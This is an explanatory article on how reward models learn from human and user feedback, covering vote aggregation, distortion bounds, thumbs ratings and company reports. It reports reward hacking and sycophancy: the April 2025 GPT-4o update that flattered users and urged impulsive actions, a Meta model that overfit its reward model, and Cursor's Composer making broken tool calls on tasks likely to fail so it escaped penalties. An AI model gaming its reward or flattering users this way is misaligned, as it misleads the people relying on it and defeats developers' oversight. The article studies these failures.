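The calculation has the highest average value, and most raters prefer it to either alternative, but the summary gets the top score because it beats the leaflet advice so reliably. From these scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose the calculation over the summary 46% of the time, but they actually choose it 60% of the time. Without the leaflet advice, the calculation would come first. A developer can therefore change which answer scores highest by adding one that nobody would want the chatbot to give.

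It is less clear how closely this fits real chatbots. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write a vast range of related answers and changes as developers collect more data.

The Borda count also gives too little weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of the customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority benefit slightly, but students who need the grant may not learn how they could afford college. A nurse voting against a dangerous dose is likewise in a minority with more at stake than the majority.

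No algorithm can always correct this distortion using comparisons alone. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B. If those who prefer B gain 3 from getting it instead of A, and those who prefer A lose 1, then B is better on average. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, B is worse. The votes are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the votes must give the same ranking in both, and it will be wrong in one of them.

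Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the more harmless one. The reward model didn't know which instruction applied. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training:

| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
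|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the helpfulness and harmlessness data lowered agreement on helpfulness by only about four points, but it made the model far worse at rejecting harmful answers than the model trained on harmlessness alone. The test involved two sets of instructions, not two groups of users, but it shows that an unrecorded difference in what raters were judging can greatly affect the scores. The researchers then proposed reward models that output a range of possible scores, so developers can see where hidden context matters.

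### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues study how much value users can lose from pooling. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could give users to the average value the method's policy gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the value they could have had.

Their model covers one prompt. Each user places a value between 0 and 1 on every answer and votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to that user's own values:

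P(user prefers A to B) = sigmoid(k × (value of A − value of B))

The number k measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. The voters are a random sample of the users whose average value the method is supposed to maximise, and the number of votes is unlimited. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

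when there are many possible answers. At k = 1, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. At k = 5, the same user picks the better one more than 99% of the time, but the bound rises to 2.53. More reliable votes make the worst case worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. Someone who votes for A every time may love it or may only slightly prefer it.

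The proof uses a population much like the one in the painkiller example. Let k be 5, and suppose 20% of users are specialists who value one detailed answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the detailed answer at 0 and each of many simpler answers at 0.1. The specialists almost always vote for the detailed answer, while the others choose it over a simpler one 38% of the time because their preference is weak. Overall, the detailed answer gets almost exactly half the votes against each simpler answer, and votes between any two simpler answers also split evenly. All the answers therefore look equally good from the votes, even though the detailed answer is worth about 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08.

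Nash learning from human feedback, a proposed method that looks for a policy no other permitted policy would beat in a head-to-head vote, reaches this bound. RLHF does worse. With no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at most the square of the bound, or 6.4 at k = 5, and at least about k when k is large. With a limit on the KL term, its distortion can grow exponentially with k.

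The exponential case involves three answers, X, Y and Z. Most people value Z highly, X slightly and Y not at all, while a tiny minority value only Y. Nearly all the comparisons involving X or Y are against Z, so the scores of X and Y depend mainly on how often each beats Z. X almost never beats Z, while the minority's votes give Y enough wins to score higher than X. The starting model hardly ever writes Z, and the KL limit keeps Z rare, so RLHF trains the model to give Y, even though X is worth far more on average.

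This requires raters to compare answers very different from those the starting model would give. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be as severe when the answers come from the starting model itself. According to Lambert, that is closer to what developers prefer.

The same calculation applies to public rankings. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to its visitors' votes, so Gölz and colleagues treat each chatbot as an alternative and each visitor's purpose and prompt as part of the hidden variation. They conclude that, in the worst case, the top-ranked chatbot could be about k times less useful to the average visitor than another on the list. Even a perfect ranking by average usefulness would show a hospital which chatbots are most useful to Arena's visitors rather than to its own staff.

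These bounds hold for every possible population, so they don't estimate the loss in any actual dataset. They also concern the average over all users, so a policy could do well on average and still serve a small group of clinicians badly. And if professionals use the chatbot but rarely vote, the guarantee applies to the voters rather than to everyone who uses the chatbot.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups. Chatbots with user accounts often have some information about who is asking. If two equally common types of user each value only one of two answers, any policy that treats everyone alike gives people half the possible value on average, while a policy with access to each user's type can give them all of it. The paper's algorithm achieves the best possible worst-case bound for every group on a list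 fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Knowing which group each user belongs to helps only if membership is related to preferences; otherwise, the original bound still applies. The error for each group also depends on how many comparisons its own members supply, so the developer needs 100 times as many comparisons in total for a group that makes up 1% of users as it would if everyone belonged. Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. People can judge coffee for themselves, so this test doesn't address raters who can't recognise a wrong dose.

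### Habits that spread during training

A chatbot could pick up the wrong habits even if its reward model scored every prompt correctly, because the policy also carries over what it learns on one prompt to others. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They argue that developers need to identify the training pressures that favour unwanted traits before they can deal with the root cause. They introduce a mathematical framework for measuring those pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition, and report verifying it in experiments on different training pipelines.

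*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such trait, reasoning aimed at earning reward. In the model, this reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training, if the training is diverse enough. Diversity favors it because a general habit can earn reward on every task, while a task-specific trick works on only one.

Specialised methods may become less common for the same reason. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In its equations, a method becomes more common only if its advantage exceeds a certain level, so training can make a correct but less general method rarer.

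The same reasoning suggests how a consumer habit might reach professional answers, although none of this work is about warmth or casual chat. Suppose reassuring the user raises the score by 0.2 on casual prompts and lowers it by 1 on professional ones, where it takes the place of a warning. If the policy can only reassure everyone or no one, reassurance raises the average score once casual prompts make up more than 83% of training. If the policy can learn to reassure only casual users, reassurance on professional prompts just lowers its score, whatever the mix.

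Developers train the policy on a mix of prompts that they can choose separately from the preference data. If nearly all of those prompts were casual, training could produce an overly reassuring chatbot, even with a reward model built on carefully balanced expert judgments.

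## Who leaves feedback in real conversations, and what they reward

Most people who use a chatbot never rate an answer, so those who do may be quite different from users as a whole. A thumbs-up depends on whether the user tends to click such buttons, how much the answer pleased them, and when they click, which is usually before they know how the advice worked out. Each of these factors could raise or lower casual users' share of the raters.

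*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports how often users rated the replies of a public chatbot that Meta ran. About 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19% of conversations contained one, but only 4.8% of the chatbot's messages got either (2.6% up and 2.2% down). Crowdworkers who judged samples of the messages called 82.5% of the unrated ones good, a larger share of the liked ones and a much smaller share of the disliked ones. The thumbs therefore did track the kind of quality that crowdworkers can see. However, most of the thumbs-downs went to replies that users found nonsensical or off topic, which are problems that take no expertise to spot.

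Reactions can be rarer still. Meta's users gave hearts to about one response in a thousand. Specialists don't seem much keener to rate answers. In Asta, a research tool for scientists, fewer than 2% of reports got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). The researchers measured success by clicks on links instead. At least 15% of reports from one of Asta's tools got one, and people who clicked links were more likely to come back than people who gave a thumbs-up. In another tool, the click rate was 5.5% for reports that an AI judge rated good and 3.8% for those it rated poor, so clicks reflect quality only loosely.

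### Feedback in the next message

Users also judge answers in what they type next. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labeled 82% as containing no judgment of the previous answer, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The team checked 200 labels by hand and found the positive and negative ones mostly right.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found little praise in WildChat, where it made up 1.25% of user messages. In another 26.5%, users tried again with a correction or more detail. These messages aren't all complaints, since some users were adding something they had forgotten to mention.

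Feedback is much more common late in a conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read just over a hundred conversations and labelled every user message after the first. Some came from WildChat and the others from LMSYS, a collection of chats from Chatbot Arena. The table shows how many messages contained feedback:

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
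| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

These rates are far above the 18% that Peng and colleagues found, partly because Liu and colleagues count rephrasing a request or asking for clarification as negative feedback. The LMSYS conversations also came from a set in which earlier researchers had found feedback. Still, Jin and colleagues see the same pattern in a far larger sample, where 83% of user messages after the fifth turn are new attempts with feedback. People who get a good answer straight away often leave, so the record overrepresents people who didn't get one.

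Users rarely praise the model, and the praise can come from people who are misusing it. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests, and many of the praised prompts in LMSYS were jailbreak attempts. In WildChat, however, the praised prompts were the best written on average, which suggests that some of the praise came from people who made demanding requests and got good answers.

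Users also complain about correct answers. Peng and colleagues found people objecting when a model had correctly refused a request, and they corrected 572 such labels in a training set of about 186,000. Although this changed only 0.3% of the data, their smaller reward model scored the refusal higher on 90.4% of test prompts that called for one, compared with 28.5% without the correction. But on harmless prompts, the correction reduced how often the model scored a helpful answer above a refusal, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

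A small but consistent bias in user feedback can therefore change how a reward model scores responses to a whole class of prompts. Refusals look much alike, which probably makes it easy for the model to learn to score them low. Safety warnings in medical answers also tend to look alike, so the model might learn to penalize them too. Wrong doses would probably be harder to learn to penalize, because they look just like correct ones.

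### Why some topics get more approval

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT show far more satisfaction than WildChat does. Chatterji and colleagues had a model look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message and label each interaction good, bad or unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. In WildChat, complaints outnumbered praise by 17 to 1. The gap probably comes from both WildChat's older models and different definitions of satisfaction, but OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave its classifier.

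The ratio of good to bad varies widely by topic. It was above 7 for self-expression (small talk, relationships, personal reflection and role play), 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia, which is mostly making and analysing images. Chatterji and colleagues also found that requests for information or advice did better than requests to produce something, both on the classifier and in direct feedback from users. On the classifier, they also did better than messages that only expressed a view or feeling, so the high ratio for self-expression doesn't simply reflect a liking for emotional talk.

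A higher ratio doesn't have to mean better answers. Suppose 30% of answers are flawed in both technical help and personal conversation, and that users complain whenever they notice a flaw and are otherwise content. If they notice 90% of the flaws in technical answers, 27% of those interactions count as bad and 73% as good, a ratio of 2.7. If they notice only 40% of the flaws in personal answers, the ratio is 88 to 12, or 7.3. Equally good answers would then produce roughly the gap that OpenAI found.

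The assumption that users notice some mistakes more easily than others is plausible. Faulty code fails when someone runs it, and a six-fingered hand in an image is visible at once, but someone who follows bad marriage advice may never trace the harm to the chatbot. Politeness could widen the gap, since people thank a chatbot more readily for sympathy than for a calculation. Chatbots are also more likely to get small talk right than a spreadsheet.

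The same problem affects the higher approval for information and advice. Users can judge a rewritten email by reading it, but they often can't check an answer about a drug interaction.

As the previous section showed, a topic's overall approval rate cancels out when developers compare answers to the same prompt, so users' preferences between answers within a topic matter more for training.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

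Anthropic has compared users' ratings with what appeared to happen to those users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 Claude.ai interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. They used a model to look for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears they have a rare disease because of common symptoms. If Claude confirms the diagnosis without caveats, the potential for false beliefs is severe.

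Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of all the rated interactions. The researchers compared this baseline with the rate for interactions that carried a moderate or severe risk, and with the rate for those that contained signs of actual harm:

| Type of harm | Approval when there was a risk | Approval when there were signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Moral judgments handed over | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
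| Personal decisions handed over | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

The low ratings in the last column partly reflect how the researchers identified harm. They counted a personal decision as harmful when the user expressed regret, such as a user who sent a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that it "wasn't me". People who say they regret following advice tend to rate it badly. The result for false beliefs is more worrying, because most of these users still believed what the chatbot had told them and so had no reason to give it a low rating.

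Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it isn't only due to personal topics getting more approval in general. But they could not see how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rely heavily on a chatbot may give it a thumbs-up whatever it writes.

The risk also varies by topic. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Anthropic found disempowerment potential in about 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5.6% of those about health, 3% of those about law and government, and 1.2% of those about business and finance. In software development it was close to zero. If users' approval of such answers distorts a reward model, the distortion is more likely to affect answers to medical questions than to programming ones.

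Ratings may also become less informative about plain errors as chatbots improve. Thumbs-ups rose from 72.8% of ratings in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Over the study period, software development's share of rated conversations fell, and disempowerment potential became more common. Sharma and colleagues suggest that fewer people may be clicking to report basic failures, which would leave other kinds of conversation overrepresented, but they can't rule out a change in the users themselves.

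They then tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers shared the users' preference. They had Claude write conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 prompts most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups. As the groups grew, the share of disempowering answers among those selected would rise if the reward model favoured them and fall if it penalized them.

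The share of disempowering answers changed little in either direction. The reward model had not learned the strong preference for them that the raw thumbs ratings suggest, but it did not correct for that preference either. The AI grader identified disempowering answers inconsistently, which could have hidden a modest effect. None of this tests specialist knowledge, so the reward model could still have learned other habits from users that matter more for professional questions.

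### What users ask for and what they correct

Other evidence from real conversations points away from a taste for casual answers. Jin and colleagues had a model summarize the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their chat histories:

| Preference | Share of users | Opposite preference | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, formal and professional | 84.5% | Casual, friendly and humorous | 4.9% |
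| Expert-level knowledge | 59.8% | Easy for beginners | 24.1% |
| Clear structure | 77.1% | Free-form and conversational | 9.1% |
| Expansive and informative | 49.9% | Concise | 36.0% |

If these preferences are typical, a reward model that reflected them would favour a professional style, which can make errors such as a wrong drug dose more convincing. But WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, so they may not resemble ChatGPT's users. A model also inferred their preferences from what they wrote. Someone who often asks for help with cover letters would seem to prefer a formal tone, but might still give a thumbs-up to a friendly answer about a headache.

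The reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on users' follow-up messages was better than eight conventional reward models at choosing the factually correct answer despite distractions of style and length. It was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight. The researchers suggest this is because users in real conversations complain about answers that are long and wrong. On RewardBench, a more general test, the model scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight conventional ones. With the amount of data held constant, feedback from ten times as many users produced better reward models.

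Researchers disagree about how useful such complaints are. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about. Training on the rewrites improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also compared rewrites based on the complaint with fresh answers written without it. A reward model preferred the rewrite only 19% of the time, or 48% when it was given the complaint.

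Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies with the AI judges. They planted errors in good answers to hard questions, such as by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial condition. They asked two models to improve the answers, with and without feedback from a simulated user. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without. The smaller one fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. When only the version written with feedback fixed the error, an AI judge preferred it 80.9% of the time for the smaller model, but just 54.6% for the larger one.

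The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints. They first used a model to remove those that reflected only one person's wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The model classified 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to anyone asking the same question. With the complaint available, the larger model resolved 89% of the problems, up from 70% without it, and the smaller model resolved 53%, up from 26%. The AI judge picked the version that had resolved the problem in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

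The results with real complaints are weaker evidence, because the researchers counted a problem as resolved if the new answer did what the user had asked. If a user wrongly insisted on a higher dose, a chatbot that gave in would count as having resolved the problem. Human checkers also agreed poorly with the automatic labels on the real complaints (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed well on the planted errors (0.81). In the experiment with planted errors, though, the simulated user always knew that the answer was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a person who has spotted an error can tell developers something an AI judge would miss, but it doesn't show how often real users spot errors.

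### Unchecked answers and silent users

Users rarely check ChatGPT's answers, at least in political conversations. *The elusive verification*, a Rutgers University working paper, reports that only 19% of the political conversations it studied contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answers. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of these conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. When they disputed an answer, 80% of the time they were mostly asserting a view they already held.

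Some users may have checked the answers elsewhere without telling the chatbot, and people probably have firmer views about politics than about drug doses. Still, a reward model trained on these disputes would learn more about users' opinions than about which answers were accurate.

Because most readers leave no feedback, ratings can hide an error even when the people who notice it are more likely to react. Suppose 1,000 people read a friendly answer that contains a wrong dose. If 900 miss the error and 2% of them click thumbs-up, while the other 100 notice it and 10% of them click thumbs-down, the answer gets 18 thumbs-ups and 10 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 64%. A correct answer full of warnings might please 1% of its readers enough to click thumbs-up and irritate another 1% enough to click thumbs-down, for an approval rate of 50%. The ratings don't distinguish the 90 people who noticed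 the wrong dose but didn't click from the 882 who missed it and didn't click.

The ratings also don't show whether any of the people who clicked were pharmacists. To study how people in different occupations use ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues used a vendor to link about 130,000 users to publicly available information about their jobs, with results only for groups of at least 100 people. Companies could link jobs to thumbs ratings in the same way to see whether nurses reward different answers than other users do, but somebody qualified would still have to read the answers to judge which were right.

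## Company reports of training on user feedback

What a chatbot learns from users' ratings depends on how its developer turns those ratings into rewards. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, have each reported the results of training on their own users' feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including fresher data, adjustments to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

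OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, but a hypothetical example shows how a new reward can outweigh an old one that hasn't changed. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 lower. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the candid answer leads by 0.5 − 2w. At a weight of 0.1 the lead is 0.3, but above 0.25 training favours the flattering answer.

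The company did not catch the problem in its checks before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups would be expected to do well on it, so it was a poor way to find out whether thumbs-ups were the wrong thing to reward.

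Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

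In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects two more explanations from staff. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, wrote that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update's original system message had unintended effects.

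None of these explanations includes the share of casual users as a cause. OpenAI did say that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, but it gave this as a reason to take more care with such conversations. Professionals may like agreement too. A lawyer who has spent a week on an argument could easily give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that calls it strong. Without a breakdown of the ratings by use, there is no way to tell whether ratings from professionals alone would have produced a less flattering model.

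### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices before the April update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report based partly on interviews with people who worked on the model. They said ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on the users' choices with a method called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

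Early versions trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected with voters on LMArena, and one person who worked on the model described the increase in daily use as a "wow" bump. This suggests a model can become much more popular without getting better at the kinds of questions specialists ask. The Journal's sources didn't say that this model got worse at them.

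OpenAI told the Journal that after the sycophancy episode it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful. In December 2025, however, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and cited topping LMArena as an example of what he wanted. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, but gave no figures for that balance.

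### Meta's social characters

The CharacterFlywheel report, by Nie and colleagues, describes a product for social chat, where professional questions are presumably rare. Users create AI characters and chat with them in Meta's apps. Meta trained 15 versions of the underlying model, starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It released the first seven internally or in small tests and opened the product to the public in late July 2024.

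The training data still differed from actual usage because the team filtered conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicate prompts, and adjusted the mix. At least 10% of the samples had to be the first turn of a conversation, and no character could supply more than 3% of the conversations. The team also tracked language, region, purpose, conversation length, and the quality and difficulty of prompts. It used stratified sampling to match either real traffic or a preset target. A company that makes a general chatbot could cap leisure chat in the same way.

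Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators for the reward. They tried models that predicted users' thumbs but decided they were unsuitable as a direct reward, for four reasons:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and reacted only to the final, concrete answer. The models therefore favoured wordy answers over questions.
- **Goodbyes.** Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common.
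- **Different ratios for different uses.** The balance of positive to negative ratings varied so much between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation, that a model could predict it by detecting the use without judging the answer.
- **Earlier messages.** The models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply.

The third reason is most closely tied to the mix of uses. A bonus for the topic alone cancels out when developers compare answers to the same prompt, but a model that has mostly learned to recognise romance is still little help in judging which reply is better. The first reason may matter more in medicine. An answer that asks about a patient's weight and liver before giving a dose could get a low score even if nobody disliked it, because people don't usually click on questions.

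Meta's method for choosing prompts introduced a further skew. The team wanted to train on difficult prompts, so it looked for those whose answers had the lowest average reward scores. But long conversations got lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and the method over-represented role play and romance fourfold. The team switched to prompts whose answers varied widely in score. A penalty shared by all of a prompt's answers doesn't affect that variation.

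A casual style can also spread through prompts alone. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so using them couldn't raise the chatbot's score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the conversation histories used as prompts, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns. A developer who discarded users' ratings but kept their chats as prompts could therefore still end up with a more casual chatbot. The experiment doesn't show whether the emojis would also appear in answers to formal questions.

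### Higher scores and less engagement

Meta's clearest failure was version 12. The table shows how often the reward model scored each new version's answers above the previous version's, along with the results of week-long A/B tests. Breadth measures how regularly people used the characters, and depth measures how much they were used by people who used them at all.

| Version | Reward-model wins on user traffic | Reward-model wins on internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
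|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user conversations, but the reward model scored it below its predecessor on most conversations from Meta's staff and contractors. Nie and colleagues conclude that Version 12 had overfitted to the user conversations, learning to exploit patterns in how the reward model scored those prompts. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

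Their own figures give only weak support for that limit. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65%, and both made large gains with users. Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points, compared with 11 or less for the others. A developer concerned about professional use could run a similar check by scoring each new version separately on professional prompts and looking for a drop in that score while the consumer score rises. But a reward model that had learned to score confident wrong answers highly would miss the problem, so specialists would have to judge at least some of the answers.

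Meta's reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on annotations up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of held-out comparisons from the September batch but only 55.8% of those from November. When annotators chatted with the characters live, agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.0%, which is no better than chance. The product and its purpose were the same, and the annotation guidelines had hardly changed. If a reward model does this much worse on character chats from two months later, its accuracy on consumer conversations is little reason to trust it on questions about drug doses. Judgments of engagement are unusually subjective, though, and preferences about accuracy might be more stable.

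### Did the characters lose other skills?

Nie and colleagues also tested their models on standard benchmarks, comparing them with Llama 3 70B, which Meta had tuned for general use. Version 7 was the last before the public launch, and version 14 is the latest with published scores.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 70B | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
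| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7 | 26.5 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 80.5 | 63.4 | 77.4 | 76.2 |

Version 7 did worse than Llama on all five benchmarks, and much worse on MATH and MBPP. The gap may be evidence that training for sociable chat damages technical skills, but public feedback can't explain it, because version 7 came out a week before the public launch. Its annotators were paid to pick engaging answers, so any harm they did came from their instructions rather than from casual users.

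The comparison also lacks a matched control, a model trained in the same way on the same amount of data but with annotators who ranked answers by accuracy. Any retraining on new material can make a model worse at things it could already do. Without the control, nobody can say how much of the 17.5-point gap on MATH comes from training for engagement.

In later versions, once the product was public and the team was training on large-scale user traffic, scores on MMLU, GPQA and MATH went up. MBPP rose to 70.0 in version 8 and then fell to 55.8 by version 14, which the report doesn't explain. The team was also mixing Llama's own training data into the early stages of training to protect its benchmark scores, so these figures don't show the effect of training on user traffic alone. These benchmarks have definite right answers, and a model could keep its scores while becoming less likely to warn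 a nurse about a patient's liver.

### A comparison with a control

An earlier Meta experiment did have a control. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the general Meta AI assistant that differed only in the weight they gave to a reward for predicted hearts. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

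| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only the differences between reward scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would pick the answer from the version with no weight on hearts about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 corresponds to about 52%. These conversions are rough because they treat every pair of answers as having the average gap.

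The hearts came disproportionately from conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and the largest increases after training were in role play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score came from a model trained on annotators' judgments of general conversation, instruction following and reasoning. So a reward drawn largely from social and personal use lowered scores on a broader set of tasks.

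Han and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than a clash of tastes. A model can improve only so much in a given number of training steps, so training it to earn hearts leaves less room to improve its helpfulness. They found that the two rewards were generally positively correlated. Adding an unrelated third goal, such as rhyming, might have reduced helpfulness just as much. Training a version that way would have shown how much of the loss came from the hearts themselves.

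Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks after training on hearts, but their length barely changed. Both heart-trained versions ended about half as many responses with a question as before. Some of those questions were only offers of further help, but a chatbot that closes conversations early gives professionals fewer chances to supply details they left out. The reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone.

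### Feedback from programmers

Cursor's feedback comes from people writing software, many of them for a living. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version that gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

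0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it is worth showing only when p is above 25%. Ordinary thumbs ratings have no equivalent of the zero, which lets the model gain by holding back when it is likely to be wrong.

Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company can release a new version and collect data on it within two hours. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is relative to the old rate, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer.

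Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can use users' reactions to train an improved model as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays is a better test than a thumbs-up given on first reading, because the programmer has had time to run the code.

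Composer still learned to game the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since those failures brought no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of editing was falling and changed the reward.

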